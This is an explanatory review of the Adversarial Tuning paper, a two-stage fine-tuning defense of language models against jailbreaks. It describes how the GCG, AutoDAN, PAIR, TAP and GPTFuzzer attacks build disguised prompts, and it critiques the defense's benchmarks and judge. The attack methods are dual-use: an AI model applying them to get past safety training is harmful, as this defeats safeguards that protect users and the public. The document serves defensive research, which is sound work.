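# Adversarial Tuning: a two-stage fine-tuning defense of language models against jailbreaks

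## The problem the method addresses

Adversarial Tuning is a method of fine-tuning a large language model so that it refuses harmful requests even when they are disguised. Liu, Xu and Liu (2024), of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), proposed it in *Adversarial Tuning*. The method generates disguised requests that get past the model's safeguards, pairs each one with a refusal, and trains the model on the pairs. It does this twice, first with requests that end in strings of odd-looking tokens and then with requests in ordinary language. The main test models were Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B, open models from 2023 that are now several generations old.

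### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It produces a reply by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A model trained only to continue web text has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore add safety training, usually on harmful requests paired with refusals and on people's ratings of different replies. After this training, a refusal is by far the most probable reply to a plainly worded harmful request.

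Safety training reliably changes the probabilities of a model's responses only for prompts that resemble the ones in the training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks work because they are unlike anything in that training, and researchers call such prompts out-of-distribution.

Liu and colleagues divide jailbreak prompts into two kinds, token-level and semantic-level. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give out a pancake recipe. A token-level prompt leaves the request intact and adds a suffix, as in "Give me a pancake recipe lamp ;; verso Tue %% of", where the suffix is invented and has no effect. In a real attack, an optimization program picks the suffix tokens for their effect on the model's probabilities, and the result is often unreadable. A semantic-level prompt, which many papers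 call prompt-level, asks for the same thing in fluent language, such as "You are a cook in a film. Talk the new kitchen hand through your Sunday breakfast, with quantities."

The authors test their defense against five published attacks:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) optimizes a suffix. At each step it uses the model's gradients to shortlist token swaps, tries a batch of them, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of a compliant reply.
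- AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak text and evolves it with a genetic algorithm, recombining and mutating candidates over many rounds.
- PAIR hands the work to a second language model, which rewrites the request, receives a score for the target's answer, and tries again.
- TAP extends PAIR by producing several rewrites at each step, as branches of a tree, and pruning those that have drifted off the topic.
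- GPTFuzzer begins with jailbreak templates written by people and has a language model mutate them.

Papers classify AutoDAN differently. Liu and colleagues group it with GCG as a token-level attack, whereas *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on a later adversarial-training method, lists it with PAIR and TAP as prompt-level. Both choices are defensible. AutoDAN attaches optimized text to the request, which fits the token-level definition, but that text consists of more or less readable English sentences, as in the example in Liu and colleagues' appendix. This affects how to read their results, because AutoDAN, one of their two "token-level" attacks, produces prompts that look much more like semantic-level ones.

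### Adversarial training as an optimization problem

The idea of training a model on inputs built to make it fail comes from work on image classifiers, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change the label. Write x for an original input and N(x) for the set of altered versions an attacker may use. Let θ stand for the model's weights, and let S(p, θ) be a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct output for input p. Adversarial training, in the form that *MIXAT* gives, looks for the weights that solve

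min over θ of [ max over p in N(x) of S(p, θ) ]

with the bracket averaged over the training examples. The inner maximization plays the attacker and finds the altered input on which the model does worst. The outer minimization plays the defender and adjusts the weights to do better on exactly that input. As the weights change, so does the worst input, and in principle the search has to start again after every update.

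For a language model, N(x) might be every suffix of a given length or every rephrasing of a request. The correct output is a safe reply s, so the loss becomes S(p, θ) = −log P(s | p, θ), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model answers prompt p with s. Liu and colleagues do not search for the prompt that maximizes this loss. They define a second one, A(p, θ) = −log P(h | p, θ), where h is a harmful target reply, typically an opening such as "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Their problem has two minimizations:

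inner step: find the prompt p* that minimizes A(p, θ), with the weights fixed

outer step: find the weights θ that minimize S(p*, θ), with the prompt fixed

The inner step looks for the prompt that makes the harmful reply most likely, and the outer step trains the model to give the safe reply to that prompt. The authors call this a min-min problem.

The two forms express the same idea because the two replies compete for probability. The model cannot give both h and s in answer to one prompt, so P(h) + P(s) can be at most 1. It follows that

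S ≥ −log(1 − e^(−A))

and a prompt that pushes A towards zero forces S up. If the harmful reply has a probability of 0.9, then A is about 0.11 and S is at least 2.3. At 0.99, A falls to 0.01 and S is at least 4.6. A prompt that is very good at producing the harmful reply is therefore also a bad case for the safe one, and the min-max search is after bad cases of that sort.

However, the match is close only near a successful attack. When the harmful reply has a probability of 0.1, the inequality only requires S to be at least 0.11, which is almost no constraint. Some prompts also raise S without lowering A, for instance by making the model produce gibberish. A min-max search would treat these as failures to train away, but the min-min search ignores them. That seems sensible for a defense against jailbreaks, since gibberish is harmless. The drawback is that the inner step looks only for one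 chosen harmful reply, while a model can comply in many other words. *MIXAT* makes a related point about training, that making one harmful sequence less likely is not enough because a language model's possible outputs are unbounded. The outer step in Adversarial Tuning avoids this problem because it raises the probability of a refusal and leaves the harmful reply out of the loss.

### Two obstacles

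Liu and colleagues name two reasons why nobody can simply drop this scheme into an ordinary fine-tuning run.

The first problem is the time needed to generate token-level prompts. An attacker can use gradients to change an image by a tiny amount, but tokens are discrete, so the inner step has to search among separate choices. A suffix of 20 tokens from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10^90 forms. GCG narrows the search to promising swaps, but it still has to run the model on a large batch of candidates at every step, for up to 500 steps in the paper's setting. The paper puts the time at around 20 minutes for a single prompt against a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100, then a standard data-center GPU.

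Regenerating the adversarial prompts throughout training would be prohibitively slow. The training set contains 468 (90%) of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public list. Generating one GCG prompt per request, at 20 minutes each, would take 156 hours on one GPU. Fine-tuning passes over the data eight times, and regenerating every prompt for each pass, as the min-max formula suggests, would take 52 days.

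The first stage of Adversarial Tuning reduces this computation. It sorts the harmful requests into groups of similar ones and optimizes a universal suffix for each group, meaning one suffix meant to work on many requests. The search for each prompt then starts from its group's suffix and needs far fewer steps than a search from scratch.

The other obstacle is obtaining out-of-distribution prompts. When Liu and colleagues wrote, the usual way was to collect them by hand, for example from Reddit and Discord, where users trade jailbreaks that have worked for them. This is slow and expensive. The collected prompts also come from attacks on other people's models, so they may not include the ones that would defeat the model the defender wants to protect.

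Stage two generates jailbreak prompts with a loop of language models instead of collecting them. One model proposes a strategy for disguising a request, another writes the disguised prompt, the target model answers, and a judge scores how harmful the answer is. If the attempt fails, the loop repeats with the earlier attempts and their scores as feedback. The target is the model after stage one, so the loop produces prompts that still jailbreak it.

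Neither stage restores the full loop of the min-max formula. In each, the authors build a set of prompts against a fixed model and then fine-tune on that set, without updating the prompts as the weights change. The model therefore trains on the worst cases for an earlier version of itself, and only new attacks on the finished model can show whether new worst cases appear after training. Other methods update their prompts during training, but this takes a lot of compute. *MIXAT* reports that R2D2, which fine-tunes on GCG suffixes and updates them during training, needs over 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model.

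### Changing the weights or adding a guard

Liu and colleagues distinguish system-level defenses, which add protections around an unchanged model, from model-level defenses, which change the model's weights. SmoothLLM and Self-Reminder are system-level defenses. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, collects the model's answer to each, and takes a majority vote, on the theory that random edits will break a finely tuned jailbreak. Self-Reminder adds text to the prompt that reminds the model to answer responsibly. Model-level defenses include ordinary safety training, adversarial training, and unlearning, which trains a model to make harmful replies less probable. Adversarial Tuning is also a model-level defense and needs no filter before or after the model.

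*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similarly named method that, unlike Adversarial Tuning, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Prompt Adversarial Tuning trains a short protective prefix that the developer puts in front of every user prompt.

The same paper shows how much a guard's value can depend on the kind of attack. Mo and colleagues placed a filter that blocks improbable-looking text in front of Vicuna-7B. GCG's success rate fell from 92% to zero because its suffixes are gibberish, while PAIR stayed at 79% and TAP at 55%, the same as without the filter. The filter would be enough for a defender worried only about unreadable suffixes, with no retraining, so fluent prompts are the better argument for changing the model itself.

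SmoothLLM has to generate several answers for every one it returns, whereas a model-level defense requires a good deal of computation once, during training, and then adds almost none per query. A defense in the weights also remains in place when a developer publishes the model for others to run, although anyone who has the weights can train them further and may undo it. The main danger of changing the weights is that the model gets worse at harmless tasks, and Liu and colleagues found some loss of this kind.

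To change the weights cheaply, they use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and in its plain form it updates every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights. Beside a chosen weight matrix W it places two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, and the model then computes with

W′ = W + BA

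Training adjusts only B and A (here A is a matrix, not the attack loss above). A typical matrix in Llama-2-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million entries. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they have 65,536 entries in total, roughly 0.4% as many. This saves enough memory to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. After training, the developer can permanently add BA to W, so the tuned model runs at the same speed as the original.

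LoRA saves nothing on the generation of prompts, which is where the 20 minutes go.

### Standing of the paper

Liu and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 7 June 2024, with the note "Preprint. Under review." on its first page. By January 2026, arXiv still listed only that first version and no journal or conference. There is no sign that the paper has passed peer review.

Released code also seems to be missing. The closest available code is usail-hkust's *Bag of Tricks*, the repository for a jailbreak benchmark that the same three authors published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. It cites Adversarial Tuning as a preprint and has scripts for two of the simpler defenses in the comparison, safety training and plain adversarial training. The adversarial training script pairs GCG prompts with safe replies from OpenAI's GPT-4 and fine-tunes with LoRA,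 so it overlaps with part of the method. The repository lists no code for the grouped universal suffixes or the stage-two loop. Anyone who wants to use the method has to rebuild those parts from the paper's pseudocode and its description of the steps.

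## Generating the prompts and fine-tuning the model

Liu and colleagues describe most steps of the two stages clearly enough to reproduce, but they leave several numbers unspecified, and a few things in the paper cannot be correct as written.

### Stage one: a suffix for each group of requests

Adversarial Tuning first adds altered copies of the requests to widen the range of wordings. Three of the alterations come from SmoothLLM and affect about 10% of the characters. Insert adds random characters, Swap replaces characters scattered through the request, and Patch replaces one unbroken stretch. The fourth, In-context, appends two sentences that tell the model to behave responsibly, so a suffix that works on such a copy must also overcome that reminder.

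Next comes the grouping. A pre-trained encoder turns request i into a vector e_i, with similar requests close together, and the k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into N clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest cluster center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats. This shrinks the sum, over all requests, of

‖e_i − c_j‖²

where c_j is the center of the cluster that request i belongs to. One suffix has to serve many requests, which is presumably easier when the requests resemble each other. The paper gives no value for N.

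To save time, the search for a cluster's suffix uses only q of the cluster's requests. Liu and colleagues write that they choose the ones farthest from the center, and they label their diagram the same way. Their printed formula instead takes the q requests with the highest cosine similarity to the center, which are the closest ones. The choice could matter because distant requests would push the suffix to cover the edges of the cluster, while central ones would fit it to the typical case. Liu and colleagues probably meant "farthest", but a reimplementation should try both.

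The search itself works like GCG, except that after every T steps the program stops to check whether the changes have helped. It puts the old suffix u and the new suffix u′ on a set of validation requests, collects the model's answers, and has the Evident Judge score them. The new suffix survives only if

ASR(u′) > ASR(u)

where an answer counts as a success if its score exceeds a threshold α, which the authors set to 2.

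The check is needed because the attack loss measures only how likely the model is to begin with something like "Sure, here is". A model can begin that way and then refuse or ramble, so the judge scores the whole answer. Judging is slow, so the method waits T steps before checking.

The validation requests are a random sample of the requests outside the q chosen ones, so many will belong to other clusters. This favors suffixes that work broadly, which somewhat conflicts with the idea of one suffix per cluster. The inequality in the rule is also strict, so the program discards any batch of changes that lowers the loss without raising the success rate. With ten validation requests, for example, the changes must make the attack succeed on at least one more request, a gain of 10 percentage points.

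Once each cluster has a suffix, the program adapts that suffix to individual requests with more GCG-style swaps. It now uses the loss for one request at a time and no longer uses a judge.

The pseudocode has two mistakes. It places the clustering and the universal-suffix search inside the loop over requests, which would repeat the compute-heavy part for each request and cancel the compute savings. Its routine for adapting a suffix also makes only one swap, whereas the authors report about 20 iterations per prompt.

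### How the Evident Judge combines scores

The Evident Judge is a panel of language models. Each model receives OpenAI's usage policies in its instructions, writes an analysis of the prompt and the answer, and gives a score. Dempster's rule, which comes from a theory of evidence, then combines the scores. Each judge splits a total weight of 1 between "jailbreak", "not a jailbreak" and, for any part it leaves uncommitted, "could be either".

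Suppose two judges both assign 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to these outcomes (invented numbers). Dempster's rule multiplies the weights for every pairing of their opinions, throws out the pairings that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The contradictory pairings weigh 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12. The pairings that support "jailbreak" are those in which both judges chose it, or one chose it and the other was undecided:

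(0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.12) = 0.72 / 0.88 ≈ 0.82

Two judges at 0.6 thus produce a joint weight of 0.82. The final score is this weight times a constant β. The paper gives no value for β, which makes the threshold of 2 hard to interpret. If β were 10, for example, a joint weight just above 0.2 would count as a jailbreak.

The paper also doesn't fully specify how a judge's score is converted into weights. It uses a triangular function that is zero up to a score a, rises to 1 at b and falls back to zero at c. As written, the formula gives the highest possible score no "jailbreak" weight unless c is above the top of the scale, and it doesn't ensure that the three weights add up to 1. The paper doesn't identify the judge models or give their number.

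A deeper problem is that Dempster's rule assumes independent sources. If the second judge in the example were a copy of the first, the arithmetic would still raise 0.6 to 0.82, with no new evidence behind it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far language-model judges fall short of independence. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompt styles each, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By their formula, n judges with average error correlation ρ are worth

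n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is about 3.5 here. On a dataset of safety judgments the same panel was worth 2.9. Better models did not help. Three frontier judges from different companies were right about 92% of the time on the main dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 judges.

Hossain and colleagues had judges choose between two answers and did not test Dempster's rule, so their numbers do not apply directly here. They still make it likely that the Evident Judge is overconfident. In stage one this probably does little harm, because a false alarm mostly wastes effort on a suffix that does not work. Overconfidence matters more in the final tests, which Adversarial Tuning scores with the same judge.

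### Stage two: rewriting requests in rounds

Training on suffixes alone may leave a model open to fluent jailbreaks. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced R2D2, found that training on GCG suffixes improved robustness against every attack tested, but less so against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. It suggested training on several kinds of attack, as stage two of Adversarial Tuning does.

The loop that generates these prompts, made up of a strategy provider, an attacker and a judge, is close to PAIR. Its main addition is the separate strategy provider. A single attacker model may keep refining one idea, so having another model plan the attack could add variety, but the paper does not test the loop without the strategy provider. It also does not report how many rounds the loop runs.

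Adversarial Tuning keeps only the prompts with high scores, then fine-tunes the stage-one model on them. This filter focuses training on the model's current weaknesses, since the model would learn little from prompts it already refuses.

### The training targets and settings

Adversarial Tuning pairs every adversarial prompt with a safe reply written by GPT-4. GPT-4 is told to assess the prompt against ethical, legal and safety standards, watch for role-play and similar tricks, and return a short analysis with a verdict of True or False. True means that the prompt is a jailbreak attempt, in which case the analysis must open with a refusal in a prescribed form, such as "As a responsible AI", and then give the reason. For the earlier pancake example, the target might be "As a responsible AI, I cannot help with this. The film role is a way of asking for a pancake recipe", with a verdict of True.

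Other methods use simpler targets, such as the single fixed refusal in R2D2. A target that identifies the jailbreak technique might teach a model to recognize the harmful request behind it, but Liu and colleagues do not compare this kind of target with a plain refusal. They also leave the exact format unclear. The instructions to GPT-4 put the analysis before the verdict, the diagram puts the verdict first, and the sample answers from the tuned models contain no verdict. The order could matter because a language model generates text one token at a time, so a verdict that comes first cannot draw on the analysis.

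Both rounds of fine-tuning minimize the safe-reply loss S from the previous section, written out token by token:

L = − Σ_t log P(s_t | p, s_1, …, s_(t−1))

Here p is the adversarial prompt and s_t is the t-th token of the safe reply. Adversarial Tuning trains LoRA matrices with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for 8 epochs (passes over the data). Training processes one example at a time, updates the weights after every two, and cuts examples off at 1,024 tokens. The paper does not give the size of the LoRA matrices or of the finished dataset. If the dataset had one prompt for each of the 468 requests and training ran on a single GPU, eight epochs would come to about 1,900 updates, all on a fixed set of prompts.

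### How much time the shared suffixes save

Liu and colleagues report that their method takes an average of 20.37 search iterations per prompt, compared with 313.37 for plain GCG and 92.25 for GCG with a universal suffix.

If time scales with the number of iterations, the 156 hours that plain GCG would need for the training set shrink to

156 × 20.37 / 313.37 ≈ 10 hours

The 156-hour total assumes 20 minutes per prompt, a figure that depends heavily on the setup. *HarmBench* also puts GCG at 20 minutes per prompt on an A100, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports roughly two hours with GCG's default implementation on a cluster of A100 and A6000 GPUs. At that speed, the totals would be 936 hours and 61 hours. Both totals would also grow fivefold if each request has four altered copies and every copy gets its own prompt.

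The 10 hours also exclude the time spent learning the universal suffixes. Suppose there are 10 clusters, with 10 requests chosen from each and 100 search steps per request. At the speed implied above, about 3.8 seconds per step, those 10,000 steps would take nearly 11 hours, roughly doubling the total. The judge adds more time, since each check requires fresh answers to the validation requests and several scores for each answer. The total in this example would still be far below 156 hours. The method therefore seems to save time, but the speedup is probably less than fifteenfold for a dataset of this size. It grows with the number of requests, because learning a cluster's suffix takes roughly the same time however many requests later start from it.

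### The speed-up theorem

The authors support the measurement with a theorem. Let L0 be the attack loss at an ordinary starting point, Lu the loss when the search starts from the universal suffix, and Lmin the lowest loss it can reach. If every iteration lowers the loss by the same amount ε, the two searches take (L0 − Lmin)/ε and (Lu − Lmin)/ε iterations, and the speed-up is

(L0 − Lmin) / (Lu − Lmin)

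With invented values of L0 = 2.5, Lu = 0.7 and Lmin = 0.5, the ratio is 2.0 / 0.2 = 10. At ε = 0.01, that means 20 iterations instead of 200.

This is little more than the observation that a search starting from a lower loss needs fewer steps if the loss falls at the same rate. The proof assumes that the universal suffix gives a better start (Lu < L0), which is the main thing one would want to know. It also treats the search as gradient descent on a smooth, locally convex loss, although GCG swaps whole tokens and cannot take small steps.

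The most doubtful assumption is that every step makes equal progress. Optimization usually slows down near the minimum, where the universal suffix is supposed to start. Suppose each step removes a fixed percentage of the remaining gap, and the search stops when the gap is 0.02. Starting from a gap of 2.0 then takes twice as many steps as starting from 0.2, so the speed-up falls from 10 to 2. *Snare* (2026), which tests a defense against suffix searches, reports a roughly similar pattern on a defended Llama-3-8B, where GCG's loss drops quickly and then levels off. An undefended model may behave differently.

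The measured iteration counts are therefore better evidence than the theorem. One plausible reason for the low average is that a search can stop as soon as the jailbreak works. Many requests may need almost no adaptation while a few need a lot, but the paper reports only averages.

### What each part contributes

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method and attacked Vicuna-13B again. The table gives the judge ASR on the AdvBench test requests and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests that they kept out of training.

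| Attack and test set | No defense | Stage one, keyword rule | Stage one, judge rule | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, AdvBench | 34.62% | 30.77% | 11.54% | 0% |
| PAIR, MaliciousInstruct | 37% | 19% | 10% | 1% |
| AutoDAN, AdvBench | 92.31% | 71.15% | 3.85% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, MaliciousInstruct | 94% | 64% | 3% | 0% |

The AdvBench test set has only 52 requests. Under PAIR, the number of successful attacks falls from 18 to 6 after stage one and to none after stage two. Under AutoDAN, it falls from 48 to 2 after stage one and to none after stage two. Stage one stops nearly all the AutoDAN attacks, whose prompts are fairly readable, but only two-thirds of the PAIR attacks.

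It is less clear why stage two helps. It adds a new kind of prompt but also another round of training on refusals, and the paper includes no run of stage two alone or of stage one repeated for the same number of updates. Eight more epochs on suffixes might also have removed some of the remaining six PAIR successes.

In the "keyword rule" column, the suffix search counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The judge rule does far better, with 2 AutoDAN successes on AdvBench instead of 37. The keyword ASR shows the same pattern, at 86.54% with the keyword rule and 3.85% with the judge rule, which eases the concern that the Evident Judge is grading a model it helped train.

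The size of the gap is still surprising, because both versions train on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the rule affects only which suffix each search starts from. Perhaps the keyword rule favors suffixes that produce gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases, and the model learns little from the resulting prompts. The paper does not examine the prompts to check this, and it reports no repeated runs.

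### How long the training suffixes need to be

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to find, so a defender would like to train on short ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) find in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M.

Their proof concerns a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinearity. Its prompt is a series of n worked examples of a linear regression problem, and it has to predict the answer to a new one. The attacker adds M further examples and shifts each by a limited amount. The part of the error bound that depends on the attack is of order

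n² × M_test² / M_train⁴

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the attack. If the attack becomes four times as long, the numerator grows 16-fold, and doubling the training length cancels this exactly. The proof requires that neither length greatly exceed n. It also fixes only the rate of growth, so it cannot tell a developer how many tokens to use.

Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training, with correlations above 0.7. For two other suffix attacks, the pattern held only on some models.

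An additional test on Vicuna-13B shows that training suffixes can also be too short. After training on 5-token suffixes, GCG succeeded 11% of the time with 5-token attack suffixes but 70% with 100-token ones. After training on 20-token suffixes, its success rate did not exceed 12% at any attack length. Training with 20-token suffixes took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

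Suffix length made little difference against PAIR, which does not use suffixes. On Vicuna-7B, training on 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42%, while 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%. This supports keeping stage one's suffixes short and spending the time saved on stage two. The evidence is indirect, though, because Fu and colleagues generated new prompts during training and filled seven-eighths of each batch with ordinary instructions, and the basic form of Adversarial Tuning does neither.

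## Judging the reported robustness and transfer

Liu and colleagues attacked their tuned models with three sets of harmful prompts. The first is the 52 AdvBench requests not used in training, and the second is the 100 requests of MaliciousInstruct, which cover ten kinds of malicious intent. Both sets contain plain requests, which the five attack programs then disguise. The third set has 1,820 ready-made jailbreak prompts, built from texts people had posted online.

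Of the two main models, Llama-2-7B has had thorough safety training, while Vicuna-13B is much easier to jailbreak because its developers trained a Llama-2 model further on conversations shared by users. The comparison includes six other defenses: Self-Reminder, SmoothLLM, unlearning, ordinary adversarial training, safety training, and RPO, which adds an optimized string of protective tokens to each prompt.

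Adversarial Tuning reports two attack success rates (ASR). Keyword ASR counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, and judge ASR uses the Evident Judge's scores.

### The main results

The table gives averages over the five attacks in percent, with keyword ASR before the slash and judge ASR after it. It leaves out RPO and unlearning, neither of which was the best of the older defenses in any column.

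| Defense | Vicuna-13B, AdvBench | Vicuna-13B, MaliciousInstruct | Llama-2-7B, AdvBench | Llama-2-7B, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.54 / 51.15 | 71.60 / 52.20 | 19.62 / 9.62 | 18.40 / 8.20 |
| Self-Reminder | 50.00 / 35.00 | 54.00 / 35.20 | 8.07 / 0.77 | 8.20 / 1.60 |
| SmoothLLM | 91.92 / 8.46 | 82.00 / 31.80 | 61.92 / 7.69 | 55.40 / 13.40 |
| Adversarial training | 61.16 / 46.15 | 58.40 / 42.80 | 20.77 / 14.23 | 21.40 / 12.40 |
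| Safety training | 59.23 / 40.77 | 64.20 / 39.00 | 19.61 / 13.08 | 21.60 / 13.40 |
| Adversarial Tuning | 2.69 / 0.00 | 2.60 / 0.20 | 3.08 / 0.00 | 1.20 / 0.00 |

The effect on Vicuna-13B is very large. The judge counted 133 successes in 260 attacks on the AdvBench requests before tuning and none afterwards. On MaliciousInstruct, successes fell from 261 in 500 attacks to one, which used PAIR. SmoothLLM, the best of the older defenses by this measure, allowed 22 successful attacks on AdvBench and 159 on MaliciousInstruct.

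Llama-2-7B had less room to improve, since Self-Reminder, which only adds a couple of sentences to the prompt, left just 2 successful attacks in 260 and 8 in 500. Adversarial Tuning left none. The one figure that got worse was GCG's keyword ASR on the AdvBench requests, which rose from 7.69% to 9.62%. This is probably noise, because the increase is from four requests to five, and the judge counted none of the five as harmful.

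An attack success rate of zero means less when the test set is small. Each of the 52 AdvBench requests is worth 1.92 percentage points, and an attack with a true success rate of 5.6% would still fail on all of them in about one test out of 20. For the 100 requests of MaliciousInstruct, the same is true of an attack with a 3% success rate. AdvBench also contains duplicates, according to the usail-hkust benchmark by the same three authors, so some test requests may closely resemble training ones. This cannot explain the whole result, because MaliciousInstruct was not used in training and the success rates there are about as low.

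Ordinary adversarial training achieves puzzlingly little. The usail-hkust benchmark describes this baseline as fine-tuning on prompts from both token-level and prompt-level attacks, which is broadly how Adversarial Tuning works too. Yet the baseline lowered the judge ASR on Vicuna-13B's AdvBench test by only 5 points, and on Llama-2-7B the rate rose. Adversarial Tuning may have better prompts or better target replies, but a poorly trained baseline would produce the same gap, and neither paper gives the number of prompts or updates used to train it.

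### New requests, familiar attacks

Adversarial Tuning describes the MaliciousInstruct test as one of "unknown" jailbreak attacks, but only the requests are new. The five attack programs are the same as in the AdvBench test, and three of them (GCG, PAIR and TAP) resemble the programs that made the training prompts.

AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer are more informative, because both start from jailbreak texts written by people, which neither training stage uses. By the judge's count, they succeeded on MaliciousInstruct 94% and 95% of the time against the undefended Vicuna-13B and never against the tuned one. With ordinary safety training, their success rates were 65% and 86%. These results are the paper's best evidence that adversarial tuning carries over to a different kind of attack.

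Liu and colleagues also sorted AutoDAN's texts into five groups by length. Across the groups, AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna-13B was 71% to 90% before tuning and 0% to 10% after. On Llama-2-7B, it was 21% to 33% before tuning and zero after. They conclude that length does not matter. The longest texts had the highest success rate on the tuned Vicuna-13B, but that rate represents five requests, too few to show whether length matters.

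### Jailbreak prompts from the web

The in-the-wild test combines the AdvBench requests with different jailbreak texts, taken from the Forbidden Question Set, a collection from Reddit, Discord and other sites. Adversarial Tuning describes combining five texts from each of eight groups with the 52 requests, which would make 2,080 prompts, but the reported total is 1,820, which corresponds to 35 texts. The table again gives keyword ASR and judge ASR in percent, with the lowest judge ASR on Vicuna-13B at the top.

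| Defense | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tuning with safety instruction | 0.99 / 0.71 | 4.18 / 1.37 |
| Safety training | 3.41 / 1.37 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| SmoothLLM | 86.32 / 1.37 | 47.20 / 4.89 |
| RPO | 80.00 / 2.09 | 1.21 / 0.27 |
| Adversarial training | 4.56 / 2.31 | 0.82 / 0.05 |
| Adversarial Tuning | 25.99 / 7.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Self-Reminder | 9.34 / 9.84 | 0.33 / 0.00 |
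| None | 30.05 / 22.14 | 0.77 / 0.11 |
| Unlearning | 54.12 / 22.80 | 0.66 / 0.05 |

Liu and colleagues claim "superior performance" over the baselines in this test, but for Vicuna-13B the claim holds only for the top row. By the judge's count, Adversarial Tuning alone let through 133 of the 1,820 prompts. Ordinary safety training let through only 25, and four of the six older defenses did better than Adversarial Tuning alone. By the keyword count, Adversarial Tuning alone barely improved on the undefended model.

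The top row adds an in-context safety instruction, apparently the same two sentences that stage one appends to some of its training requests. The usail-hkust benchmark uses exactly these sentences for Self-Reminder, so the row seems to combine the tuned weights with a rival defense. That is acceptable, and the result on Vicuna-13B is the best in the table. But a fair comparison would add the same sentences to the model with ordinary safety training, and the paper doesn't report this test.

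On Llama-2-7B, the instruction made the defense worse. The judge counted 25 successful attacks with the instruction and none without it, compared with only 2 on the undefended model. The authors say that a model with strong safety training does not benefit from the instruction, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a deterioration.

The weak result on Vicuna-13B is also hard to reconcile with the zero for GPTFuzzer, which starts from handwritten templates similar to the in-the-wild prompts and can make up to 200 queries per request. A model that withstands this search should usually withstand the templates it starts from. Perhaps the web texts are longer or stranger than GPTFuzzer's templates, or perhaps the two tests used different versions of the tuned model. Adversarial Tuning does not discuss the discrepancy. The in-the-wild figure is more relevant to a developer worried about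 users who copy jailbreaks from forums.

### What the two scores count

Keyword ASR has an obvious weakness here, because it would count a tuned model as safe if the model opened with a refusal phrase and then complied. The prescribed openings for the training replies include "As a responsible AI", "I apologize" and "As a language model", all of which are on the paper's list of refusal phrases. The judge scores the whole answer and rated almost none harmful in the main tests, so the tuned models do seem to refuse.

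The printed list also misses some refusals. A tuned model's sample answer to a GCG prompt begins "I cannot provide advice", which matches none of the phrases and would count as a jailbreak. Such misses may explain why GCG still has a keyword ASR of 11.54% on the tuned Vicuna-13B although its judge ASR is zero.

The authors may not have used the list they printed, though. The usail-hkust benchmark has a much longer list that includes "I cannot provide", yet its keyword scores on MaliciousInstruct are identical to those in the Adversarial Tuning paper in all 70 cases (five attacks on two models, with no defense and with each of the six older defenses).

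The identical scores suggest that both papers scored the same answers, so the Evident Judge can be checked against the benchmark's judge. The benchmark used a single GPT-4 judge with a scale of 1 to 10 and a threshold of 5. Over the 70 cases, the attack success rates from the two judges differ by about 3 points on average and by 16 at most, so the Evident Judge seems reasonable for scoring the older defenses.

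The tuned models have no such second scores, although the risk of a shared blind spot is greater for them because the Evident Judge also helped select the training prompts. If it gives low scores to some kind of harmful answer, prompts that lead to such answers are likely to drop out of the training set, and the final test will miss those answers as well.

SmoothLLM shows how far the two scores can diverge. In the AdvBench test on Vicuna-13B, it had the worst keyword ASR, 91.92%, and the best judge ASR of the older defenses, 8.46%. The usail-hkust benchmark prints one of SmoothLLM's answers to a disguised request. The answer is a sentence in capital letters, without spaces, that has no connection to the request. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase but is harmless.

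The judge ASR can also be higher than the keyword ASR. For GPTFuzzer against the undefended Vicuna-13B, the keyword ASR was 78.85% and the judge ASR was 92.31%, presumably because some harmful answers contain a stock phrase as a disclaimer. Adversarial Tuning has low rates on both scores in the main tests, so irrelevant answers like SmoothLLM's cannot explain its results. But every request in these tests is harmful, so neither score can show whether a model recognizes jailbreaks or simply refuses everything.

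### How hard the attacks tried

GCG almost certainly ran against the tuned model with full access to its weights. Its attack budget, the average number of queries it needed, was 467 for AdvBench and 489 for MaliciousInstruct (487 in the paper's text) on the tuned Vicuna-13B, compared with 107 and 121 on the undefended model. Testers sometimes make a defense look strong by replaying prompts optimized against the undefended model, which would have required no search here.

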